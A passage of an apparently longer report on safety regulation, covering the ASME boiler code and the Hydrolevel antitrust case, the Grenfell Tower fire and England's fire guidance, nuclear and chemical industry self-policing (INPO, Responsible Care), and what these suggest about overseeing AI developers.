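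### From insurers' inspections to a national code

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land, so insurers did much of the inspecting there. An insurer had to pay if a boiler it insured exploded, which gave it a reason to send a competent inspector and refuse to cover a dangerous boiler. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 lost nothing if they passed a bad one. But insurers had no power over owners who didn't buy insurance.

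After the Brockton disaster, Massachusetts set up a board in 1907 to write boiler rules with legal force. Other states began to write their own, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. Manufacturers who sold across state lines had a commercial reason to want uniform rules.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on a national boiler code in 1911 and published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915. ASME's general counsel calls the code "an outgrowth of tragedy" after the Grover explosion (*Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri*, 2026). The code was not legally binding until states and cities incorporated it by reference. By 1982, 46 states had adopted it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982).

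States also had to enforce the code uniformly, or manufacturers would still have faced different demands in each one. In 1919 the chief boiler inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which sets common qualifications for inspectors. A manufacturer now needs ASME's authorisation to put the ASME mark on a boiler. An inspector who holds a National Board commission, and usually works for an insurer, checks the boiler during construction and signs the paperwork. Most states require further inspections after installation. An owner who skips them can lose the right to run the boiler and may struggle to insure it.

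### How volunteers write and interpret the code

ASME's governing body delegates the code to a committee of volunteers from industry and government, which divides the work among subcommittees. The committee revises the code regularly, and ASME now publishes a new edition every two years. The code was about 18,000 pages long in 1982.

Many of the code's rules specify a result and leave the design to the manufacturer. For example, a heating boiler can overheat or explode if its water runs low, so the code requires a device that automatically cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. This leaves room for new designs, but someone has to decide whether each one complies.

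Those decisions were a large part of the committee's work. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. Staff passed questions to the relevant subcommittee, whose chairman could answer without consulting the other members if he called the reply "unofficial".

### How much safer the code made boilers

The rarity of boiler explosions in the United States today does not prove that the code worked. Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, for example, but we can't calculate the risk from each boiler without knowing how many were in use. If explosions and boilers both fall by half, each boiler is as dangerous as before. Factories replaced many steam engines with electric motors in the decades after ASME published the code, so explosions would have fallen even without it.

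Boilers also improved as builders moved from iron to better steel and from riveted joints, whose overlapping plates could hide cracks, to welded ones. The code deserves some of the credit because its requirements for steel, and later for welds, made careless manufacturers adopt what careful ones were already doing. But steelmakers and welders would have made progress without it.

States adopted the code at different times, so researchers could separate its effect from national trends by comparing early and late adopters, as they did with the English intensive care units that joined a programme in stages. They would need the number of boilers in each state as well as the number of explosions. The best available evidence that the code helped is the 1852 Act, which cut explosions through compulsory testing and independent inspectors. States used the same methods to enforce the code, but how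 much the code itself contributed remains uncertain.

### The Hydrolevel case

In 1971 two members of an ASME subcommittee used the code against a competitor of McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs for decades. The competitor, a small company called Hydrolevel, offered a version with a time delay and had won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee, which interpreted the rule on these devices. He met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford insurer, and they helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code.

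ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, so he answered a question he had helped to write. His reply, sent on ASME's stationery over a staff member's signature, said that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. This was wrong as a general statement, because a cutoff placed high enough could act in time despite the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

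Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays. But James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, had suggested a warning paragraph for the letter, and customers remained wary. ASME investigated in 1974 after the *Wall Street Journal* covered the dispute, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. It did not discover James's part in the original letter, which became known only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but had to sell its assets for salvage value before the trial.

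In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. The majority held that the society was liable under competition law for what its officials did with its apparent authority, even if it had neither approved their actions nor gained from them. The judges reasoned that a narrower rule would encourage ASME to know as little as possible about its volunteers' conduct. The dissenters objected that a single fraudulent answer among thousands had exposed a non-profit body to triple damages that could cripple it.

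The majority's argument is stronger, because ASME had chosen a procedure that let one man answer alone, and ASME could easily change it. The dissenters' fear also proved exaggerated. ASME settled for $4.75 million, a little under 40% of its annual budget at the time of the ruling, and still publishes the code. But the case doesn't show how common such abuse was. ASME's own investigators missed this one, and most companies in Hydrolevel's position would not have had a Senate hearing to uncover the evidence.

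### Paying to read the law

Like other standards bodies, ASME sells its texts even after they become law, and it uses the money to write new ones. Federal appeals courts have disagreed for decades about whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. According to the Congressional Research Service, rulings in 1980 and 2002 suggested or held that it does, while rulings in 1994 and 1997 reached the opposite conclusion. More recently, courts have mostly avoided the question and asked instead whether posting the text is fair use.

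The latest appeal ruling, the Third Circuit's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (April 2026), let a for-profit company keep online standards that had been incorporated into law while its case continued. The case concerned ten standards for steel and aluminium that Philadelphia had adopted through its building code. The judges sided with UpCodes mainly because it published the standards as law, in the versions that were still binding, even though the standards body had since updated nine of the ten.

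The judges could not tell how much this would hurt the standards body. It gets about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, but they did not know how much of that came from standards that governments had made law. The April ruling was the most recent event listed in Law360's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc. et al* (2026).

Congress is considering a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which senators reintroduced in March 2026 (IPWatchdog (2026)). A standards body would keep its copyright in text incorporated into law if it let the public read that text online for free. It could still charge for printing and downloading. The National Fire Protection Association, which already lets people read its codes online for free, supports the bill. Public-access groups oppose it because they think nobody should control access to the law.

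ASME also opposes the bill, for the opposite reason. Delli Venneri told a House subcommittee in April that it favours organisations that write codes for governments to enact word for word. ASME writes mainly for industry, and any town could oblige it to give a standard away by citing it in a local law. He is right that ASME cannot stop a government from doing this. But legal adoption also benefits ASME, since a manufacturer has much more reason to buy a code that 46 states enforce. It may be fairer for governments to pay a set royalty when they turn a private standard into law, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. Taxpayers would then help pay to write the rules, and the public could read them for free.

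## Fire safety guidance and the Grenfell Tower fire

American states made the boiler code law, and independent inspectors checked boilers against it. English building law instead states the result a wall must achieve, and official guidance suggests ways to achieve it. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in panels with a flammable plastic core. The law already required walls that resisted the spread of fire, but the guidance did not clearly rule out the panels, and the people who chose and approved them relied on the guidance and on one another.

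### A one-sentence rule

England's 1976 building regulations were detailed and ran to 306 pages. In 1979 the minister responsible, Michael Heseltine, called for "maximum self-regulation", and the 1985 regulations had only 25 pages and no technical requirements. The rule on outside walls has changed little since then. It requires them to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position.

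The technical detail moved into Approved Documents, which the government department in charge of building publishes under the Building Act 1984. The first edition of Approved Document B, which covers fire, was much like the old regulations, but officials expected to revise it more often than they would a law as new products appeared.

Nobody has to follow an Approved Document, but under section 7 of the Act, anyone accused of breaking the regulations can use having followed it as evidence in their favour, and failing to follow it can be used against them. Parliament gave this guidance its weight in court directly, whereas medical guidelines get theirs from judges.

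The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024 by a panel under the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, concluded that section 7 had a greater effect than Parliament may have envisaged. Designers, contractors and inspectors came to treat the guidance as the regulations themselves. Some may have cynically wanted the legal protection whether or not the building was safe, but the panel suspected that many more simply preferred specific instructions. H. L. Malhotra, a veteran fire researcher, wrote in 1986 that responsibility was shifting from the authorities to designers and contractors, and that the consequences might take two or three decades to appear.

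### How the cladding standard weakened

For tall buildings, the guidance relied on a grade called Class 0, which describes how a material's surface behaves in small laboratory tests. A material can meet this grade and still burn.

When Class 0 first appeared in the regulations in 1965, its definition was strict. A panel with a combustible core qualified only if its exposed face had a non-combustible layer at least an eighth of an inch (3.2 mm) thick and no air could reach the other face. Inner London had separate rules, but under this definition the Grenfell panels would have failed both conditions, because they had 3 mm of polyethylene between two 0.5 mm aluminium sheets, with an air gap behind them. The 1972 regulations replaced the definition with a surface test, which aluminium-faced panels were much more likely to pass. The 1985 guidance then dropped the explicit instruction to test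 the surface together with whatever was bonded to it.

| Rules | Height at which they applied | Cladding surface | Rest of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 regulations | 15 m | Class 0 | Non-combustible |
| 1985 guidance | 15 m | Class 0 | Limited combustibility |
| 1992 guidance | 20 m | Class 0, with a warning that this might not be enough | Limited combustibility for insulation only |
| 2000 guidance | 18 m | Class 0 with the same warning, or a large-scale test | Limited combustibility for insulation in ventilated cavities |
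| 2006 guidance | 18 m | Class 0 or European class B, without the specific warning | Limited combustibility for insulation and "filler material" |

From 2006, designers could also ignore the last two columns if the whole wall passed a large-scale test. The wording on outside walls then stayed the same until the fire 11 years later.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Class 0 had never been an appropriate standard for cladding panels like those on the tower. A former official could not explain why the department had applied a grade meant for internal linings to the outside of buildings. After the fire, some people argued that the phrase "filler material" in the guidance covered the core of a panel, which would have ruled out polyethylene. The Inquiry disagreed, because in context the phrase meant material for filling gaps. But the Building Control Alliance, an industry group, had published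 advice supporting a stricter reading, under which everything in the wall had to be of limited combustibility, so inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same wall.

The guidance was also more deeply flawed because it assumed that a fire would stay in the flat where it started, so other residents could safely stay put. That was reasonable for a concrete tower, but not for one wrapped in a continuous layer of combustible material. None of the witnesses from the department or the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the government's former fire laboratory, seemed to have recognised this.

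### How the panels reached the tower

The refurbishment, which ran from 2012 to 2016, was meant to make the tower warmer and improve its appearance. The project team first planned to use zinc panels, then switched to aluminium ones with a polyethylene core, which saved nearly £300,000.

The panels on Grenfell Tower were folded into box shapes called cassettes. The manufacturer, Arconic, had test results from 2004 onwards showing that the panels burned far more fiercely in this form than when riveted flat. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, did not have those results when it certified in 2008 that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger.

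Most of the insulation was a plastic foam made by Celotex, which was not of limited combustibility and so did not meet the guidance's ordinary recommendations. The guidance also accepted walls that passed a large-scale test, in which testers build a wall at least 8 metres high and light a stack of timber in an opening at the bottom. The wall fails if the temperature 5 metres above the opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes. Celotex's foam had passed in 2014, but in a wall with different cladding and with fire-resistant boards that the company left out of its marketing. A pass applies only to the exact wall tested, and nobody had tested Grenfell's. When the government tested a similar combination of panels and foam after the fire, flames reached the top of the wall in less than nine minutes.

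The professionals each relied on someone else. The architects, Studio E, had never overclad a high-rise building and relied on the fire consultants, Exova, and the cladding contractor, Harley. Exova reported that the work would not worsen the spread of fire outside the building, and promised an analysis to confirm this but never supplied it. Harley relied on the architects, the manufacturers and the council's building inspectors. The council approved the work and issued a completion certificate in 2016, even though the guidance clearly called for fire barriers around the windows and the builders had not fitted them.

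Most of the witnesses involved in the design either thought they had used the guidance's ordinary route or did not know which route they had used. The surface of the panels arguably met the recommended standard, but the insulation and the window barriers did not, so obeying bad guidance explains only part of what went wrong at Grenfell.

### Twenty-six years of warnings

In April 1991 a fire climbed all 11 storeys of Knowsley Heights, a block near Liverpool with plastic panels rated Class 0. Everyone escaped. BRE's investigators seem to have assumed that Class 0 meant non-combustible, and their report did not mention that the panels could burn. According to a note from that week, the department's press office asked officials "to play down the issue of the fire". Other towers were getting similar cladding under the same government programme.

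After a fatal fire at Garnock Court in Scotland in 1999, a committee of MPs recommended that cladding on tall buildings should be either entirely non-combustible or proven in a large-scale test. In 2001 BRE tested aluminium panels with polyethylene cores for the department, and flames rose about 20 metres within five minutes. The department did not publish the results or tighten the guidance.

A fire at another London tower, Lakanal House, killed six people in 2009. The coroner asked the department in 2013 to make the guidance on outside walls clearer, but it had not published a revision by the time of the Grenfell fire. In 2014 cladding specialists told the official responsible for Approved Document B that the wording did not clearly cover panel cores. He agreed to publish a clarification but never did.

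The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the department was well aware of the risks by 2016 and failed to act. It found that the department had left a relatively junior official in charge of vital guidance without enough supervision, and that its enthusiasm for deregulation had led it to delay or disregard even matters of life and death. The Inquiry also criticised the manufacturers for dishonesty and almost every firm on the project for incompetence. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* notes that in 2024 police were investigating 19 organisations and 58 people, and expected no charges before late 2026.

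### Thousands of other buildings

By the end of July 2026, the government had identified 4,697 residential buildings in England at least 11 metres high with unsafe cladding, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026). Owners had finished repairs on 1,833 (39%), and work had not started on 2,146. The 4,697 include 516 high-rises with aluminium composite panels like Grenfell's, and owners have repaired 93% of those. The ministry estimates that the true total is between 5,900 and 7,400 buildings, and that repairs will cost £11.8 billion to £22.7 billion.

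*Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) describes the 4,697 as buildings awaiting repair, but that figure includes buildings already repaired. It also rises when records improve. In July it rose by 228, mostly because the ministry added social housing that landlords had already repaired. The figure excludes buildings under 11 metres, although the government began to fund repairs to some of these in 2026 (Loc, *Cladding funding extended to low-rise buildings*, 2026).

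MHCLG estimates that 26% to 31% of residential buildings of 18 metres or more have or had unsafe cladding, even though the guidance was strictest for buildings of that height. A few careless firms could not have caused a failure on that scale.

### The ban and the new regulator

In December 2018, 18 months after the fire, the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student halls with a floor at least 18 metres up. The ban also covers major work on existing buildings of these kinds. The main materials in the wall must be European class A1 or A2-s1,d0. The old guidance had accepted class B-s3,d2, where "s3" and "d2" mean no limit on smoke or burning droplets. To pass one of the tests for A2, a material must release no more than 3 megajoules of heat per kilogram, and polyethylene releases about 45. A designer can look up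 a panel's class without deciding what "adequately" means. In 2022 ministers banned metal panels with plain polyethylene cores on new buildings of any height.

The legal requirement that walls adequately resist fire is still in force, so the ban sets a minimum for the riskiest buildings.

The Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator, which took over building control for residential buildings of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. Developers of these buildings now need its approval before they start construction and again before anyone moves in, and they can no longer choose their own inspector, as the 1984 Act had allowed. In January 2026 the government moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive and into a separate body, a step towards the single construction regulator that Moore-Bick's panel had recommended.

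Loc reports that approvals take 33 weeks, while the legal target is 8 or 12 weeks depending on the type of work. This delays repairs to dangerous cladding as well as new homes. *Will the government’s new remediation bill actually work?* (Apps, 2026) describes MPs taking evidence in November on a bill meant to speed up the repairs.

The department also removed Class 0 from Approved Document B in March 2025, and from September 2026 the guidance calls for a second staircase in new residential buildings over 18 metres. The UK government has accepted all the recommendations that the panel addressed to it. Its annual update, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* (2026), also covers a review of Approved Document B and a wider review of building guidance. The public can follow progress on each recommendation through the Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase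 2 recommendations* (2025), an online tracker last updated in October 2026, whereas no such tracker existed when the department let the coroner's request lapse.

### Were the rules wrong, or only the guidance and inspection?

One explanation is that outcome-based rules are a mistake when lives are at stake. The word "adequately" leaves the decision to people who may lack the skill to make it, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that many construction professionals were not competent to judge which materials met the general requirement. The flexibility also made officials less careful about the guidance. Under the old regulations, when a good new product failed an outdated test, officials had a reason to update the test. After 1985 the product's maker could show compliance another way, so reviewing the tests became less urgent.

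KHL's *What can be done to solve the global cladding crisis?* reports that France and Germany had banned combustible cladding on tall buildings before 2017, while Britain, Australia and Spain used outcome-based rules and acted only after Grenfell. But it also mentions reports of combustible panels on tall buildings in France and Germany, so a ban needs inspectors too.

The other explanation is that the system was sound and people ran it badly. Moore-Bick concluded in 2019 that the tower's walls breached the legal requirement, but the guidance wrongly allowed them through Class 0, a specific technical standard of the kind that critics of outcome-based rules would prefer. The definition of Class 0 also began to weaken in 1972, while the standard was still part of the regulations. Builders did not follow even the clear parts of the guidance, and a competent inspector could have noticed the missing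 barriers.

Australia, which also has outcome-based rules, had a similar fire in November 2014, when flames climbed the 23-storey Lacrosse Tower in Melbourne, which had the same type of cladding as Grenfell. When testers later set fire to the panels, they had to stop after 93 seconds, according to Inside Housing's *What Australia is doing to prevent a repeat of Grenfell*. Nobody died in the fire, and Inside Housing's *The cladding crisis down under* credits the sprinklers, fire alarms and nearby exits that Australian regulations required, none of which Grenfell had.

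Australia's better outcome came from these other protections rather than from better control of cladding, since hundreds of other Australian buildings also had dangerous panels. Professionals there had made similar mistakes. In 2019 a tribunal ordered the Lacrosse builder to compensate the flat owners, and ordered the fire engineer, building surveyor and architect to reimburse the builder for most of that sum.

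The second explanation is stronger for Grenfell, because the wall did not follow the guidance and nobody checked it properly. But it doesn't explain why more than a quarter of England's tall residential buildings ended up with unsafe cladding. An outcome-based rule depends on good guidance, since most builders cannot apply the rule without help, and section 7 gave them a reason to stop thinking about safety once they had followed the guidance. The English system needed officials to keep Approved Document B up to date and independent experts to check unusual designs, and for decades neither happened.

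The 2018 ban also weakens the usual argument that guidance is quicker to change than law. Ministers took 18 months after the fire to legislate, but the guidance had gone 11 years without a correction that specialists had asked for.

A ban on known hazards does not cover unfamiliar materials, which someone will have to judge against the general requirement. The panel therefore recommended making fire engineering a regulated profession. *Report of Dr Barbara Lane*, written by one of the Inquiry's experts, cites Australia's move to license fire engineers as an example. In England, anyone could still call themselves a fire engineer at the time of the fire.

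## Industry self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The plants have become far more reliable, though it is hard to tell how much the inspections contributed. Chemical companies agreed on common standards, under a programme called Responsible Care, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, but for years they let each company assess itself and expelled nobody. The programme does not seem to have cut its members' pollution, but it may have cut their accidents.

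### How nuclear companies inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, which comes mainly from their dues.

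INPO sends teams to each plant to compare it with standards that often go beyond federal rules. The teams include staff from other companies' plants, and about a third of INPO's technical employees are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. Inspectors therefore know the work, and many take ideas back to their own plants. INPO gives each plant a written report and an overall numerical rating. It lists serious gaps as "areas for improvement" and later checks that the plant has dealt with them. INPO used to assess plants every couple of years but now also monitors their data continuously.

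The rating matters because other chief executives pay attention to it. They must attend a meeting on the evaluations, and those with poor plants must explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

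If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. INPO's ratings also affect insurance premiums, and INPO passes its reports to the insurer that the nuclear companies collectively own. Jack Devanney, a blogger who prefers INPO's inspectors to the NRC's, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

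Companies also have a financial reason to care about their rivals' plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every reactor operator in the country must contribute. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, takes its title from a remark by the institute's founding chairman that each operator was a hostage of all the others.

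### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's best-known success also shows how much it depended on the regulator. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. For years INPO had pressed the company to improve its management, with little result. In early 1988 INPO blamed the company's senior executives for the failure, and the president and the chairman soon left. The plant restarted in 1989 under new leaders.

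Peer pressure did not stop the operators from sleeping on the job, and private criticism carried no penalty that the company feared. But the NRC's order alone might not have changed the company's leadership. The NRC judges whether a plant complies with the rules, and other nuclear executives were better placed to say that the company's managers were not up to the job.

INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections both failed to stop years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC had wanted plants at risk of such leaks to inspect for them by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002. The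 plant's owner later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC, and paid $28 million.

Critics had already complained that the NRC was too lenient. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made, some of which the NRC had considered resolved as early as 1978. A weak regulator misses problems itself and also gives companies less reason to listen to INPO.

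INPO responded to such failures by paying more attention to how a plant's staff think about safety. It published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), and its teams now examine safety culture in every evaluation and discuss it with the company's chief executive. This is a sensible response to Davis-Besse, where people had seen the deposits from the leak and kept the reactor running, but attitudes are harder to inspect than equipment.

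### What the record of the reactors shows

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year. The average is now less than once a year, though sudden shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. Reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010.

Most of this improvement would have made money for the owners anyway, because a reactor that is shut down earns nothing. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Rees, who drew on more than a hundred interviews, credits INPO with transforming the industry. Interviews are good evidence of how the pressure worked and why executives took it seriously, but they can't separate INPO's effect from the regulator's.

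Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety. Davis-Besse was generating electricity while its reactor lid corroded, and shutting it down for an inspection would have made its figures look worse.

### Why the reports are secret

INPO does not publish its evaluations, and members may not pass them to outsiders. It says plant staff will speak frankly only if they know INPO will use the information privately and constructively. This is plausible. When Ontario made hospitals publish their use of the surgical checklist, the hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, and a plant whose rating appeared in the newspapers would have a similar incentive to hide its problems.

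Despite its usual secrecy, if INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and the company doesn't report it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. Otherwise the public has to trust the inspectors. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, largely because INPO had provided them voluntarily.

INPO's president, Robert Willard, told a conference in March 2026 that the institute had not been very open with the NRC 13 years earlier but was now much more open, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). An NRC official said at the same conference that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's decline before the regulator did, while the plant still met every federal requirement.

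At the same conference, NRC officials discussed scaling back their oversight because the industry had performed so well for so long. Industry speakers replied that companies and INPO would keep checking. But INPO's checks work partly because the NRC can close a plant. If the NRC inspects less, the public will also depend more on INPO reports that the public can't read.

### Responsible Care

The Bhopal leak, at a pesticide plant owned by an American company's Indian subsidiary, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Nash finds that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

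Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, workers' safety and other matters. The codes told companies what to do but not what results to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose how much, and in theory could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so, partly because competition law limits how far companies can jointly punish a rival.

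### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government. They gave more weight to chemicals with lower spill-reporting thresholds, so a pound of a substance with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated the expected yearly releases for a plant of a given size and type, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that estimate.

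Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others of their size and type. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 only non-members improved faster than before.

King and Lenox acknowledge a weakness in this result. When they compared each company with its own past record, to remove lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. Only the few companies that joined or left during the study inform this comparison, so it is a poor test of whether membership made companies worse. It also gave no sign that membership helped.

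Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt differently with the problem that companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. Because a company joins as a whole, pressure on one plant can bring in the others. If Dow joined because of local politics in New Jersey, say, its Louisiana plant would become a member for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. Using such pressure on companies' other plants, the researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to between three and four years of that decline.

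The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana. Such spread would make members look cleaner than the programme had made them, so it can't explain the bad result. The size of the effect is less certain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the research, found that the intensity of air pollution rose by 7% to 9% in some calculations but found no increase in others. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

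### Accidents

The same two researchers found a much better result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. That implies about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The true effect could be anywhere in that range, but both methods estimated a reduction.

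Companies probably took accidents more seriously than emissions because an explosion destroys their own equipment, injures their own workers and makes the news, while emissions within legal limits may cost them nothing. Accidents also hurt rivals. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied share prices after chemical accidents in the United States. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible.

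The programme therefore did what the industry wanted, whether investors were responding to safer plants or to better publicity. But it protected non-members as much as members, so companies could benefit without joining. Its success also weakened the original incentive, since a company has less reason to police its rivals once their accidents no longer hurt it.

### Outside certification

In 2002 Terry Yosie of the trade association defended Responsible Care, saying the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005 members needed certification from an outside auditor. King, citing a government report, has said that his research with Lenox helped bring about improvements (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

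Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change and found little support for that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were.

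| Study | Plants | Years | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Slower fall in pollution, or no difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Pollution 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Accidents 69.3% lower, or a smaller fall |
| *Third-Party Certification* | 821 | 1996–2010 | No clear effect of certification on emissions |
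| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | No clear effect of certification on accidents |

Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But the auditors mainly certified a company's management system, as the Joint Commission does with hospitals' use of AI, and a company with good procedures can still release a lot of toxic chemicals. Even when an auditor finds a problem, someone has to be willing to act on it.

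### Why companies free-ride

King and Lenox attribute the poor results to free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. If nobody checks or expels members, a dirty company can join for the reputation and carry on as before. Outsiders can't tell it from the clean members, so the clean ones get less credit for what they spend.

Suppose a company can clean up a plant for $10 million, and the resulting better reputation is worth $80 million to the industry, shared equally among its members. With 160 members, each gains $0.5 million, so the company loses $9.5 million by cleaning up, although the industry gains $70 million overall. It will clean up only if the penalty for refusing is more than $9.5 million. With 22 members, as in INPO, the company's share of the benefit is $3.6 million and the penalty needed drops to $6.4 million, so having few members reduces the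 incentive to refuse but doesn't remove it.

The nuclear case fits this explanation well. Every operator belongs to INPO, so a bad one can't use membership to look better than others, and inspectors visit the plants instead of relying on a signed form. A bad rating costs money. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from well-informed outsiders.

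But the two industries differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that penalties caused their different results. Nuclear companies were mostly regulated monopolies in the 1980s and had little to lose by helping one another. They kept cooperating after some began to compete, which suggests that monopoly was not essential, though by then INPO was well established. The fall in chemical accidents shows that a programme without expulsions can have some effect when its members already want the result.

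### Conditions that AI companies may lack

Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. Nuclear operators need a federal licence, so their industry knows which companies should belong to its self-policing body. But a new or foreign AI developer could stay outside such a body and still cause an accident that damaged its members.

AI companies also don't insure one another as reactor operators do. An accident at one could bring stricter laws for all, but chemical companies had a similar shared reputation, and it did not make them cut pollution. AI companies' voluntary safety pledges resemble early Responsible Care in that each company judges its own compliance.

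Secrecy would also be difficult, because an AI engineer inspecting a rival might learn how to build its next model. An engineer on loan from another power company learns little at a nuclear plant that would help to take the plant's customers. Independent inspectors would reduce that risk but would lack some of the current expertise that INPO gets from its members. The public might also reject confidential reports on AI, especially if no regulator could shut a system down.

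Legislators could give AI developers a financial stake in one another's safety, which they now lack, by making them contribute to the cost of one another's worst accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators. Developers would then have a reason to demand inspections of their rivals. Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, and the law would have to define an AI accident, which is much harder than defining a nuclear one.

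## AI developers: voluntary commitments and the first statutes

Nuclear operators listen to their peers partly because a regulator can close a plant. Until recently, no government had comparable power over the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Those companies worked mainly under promises they had written themselves or signed at a government's request. Researchers found public evidence for about half of what 16 companies had promised the White House, starting in 2023. The European Union and California have only recently gained the power to fine developers. New York City has had a law on hiring software since 2021, but weak enforcement has left it with little visible effect.

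### A profession without a licence

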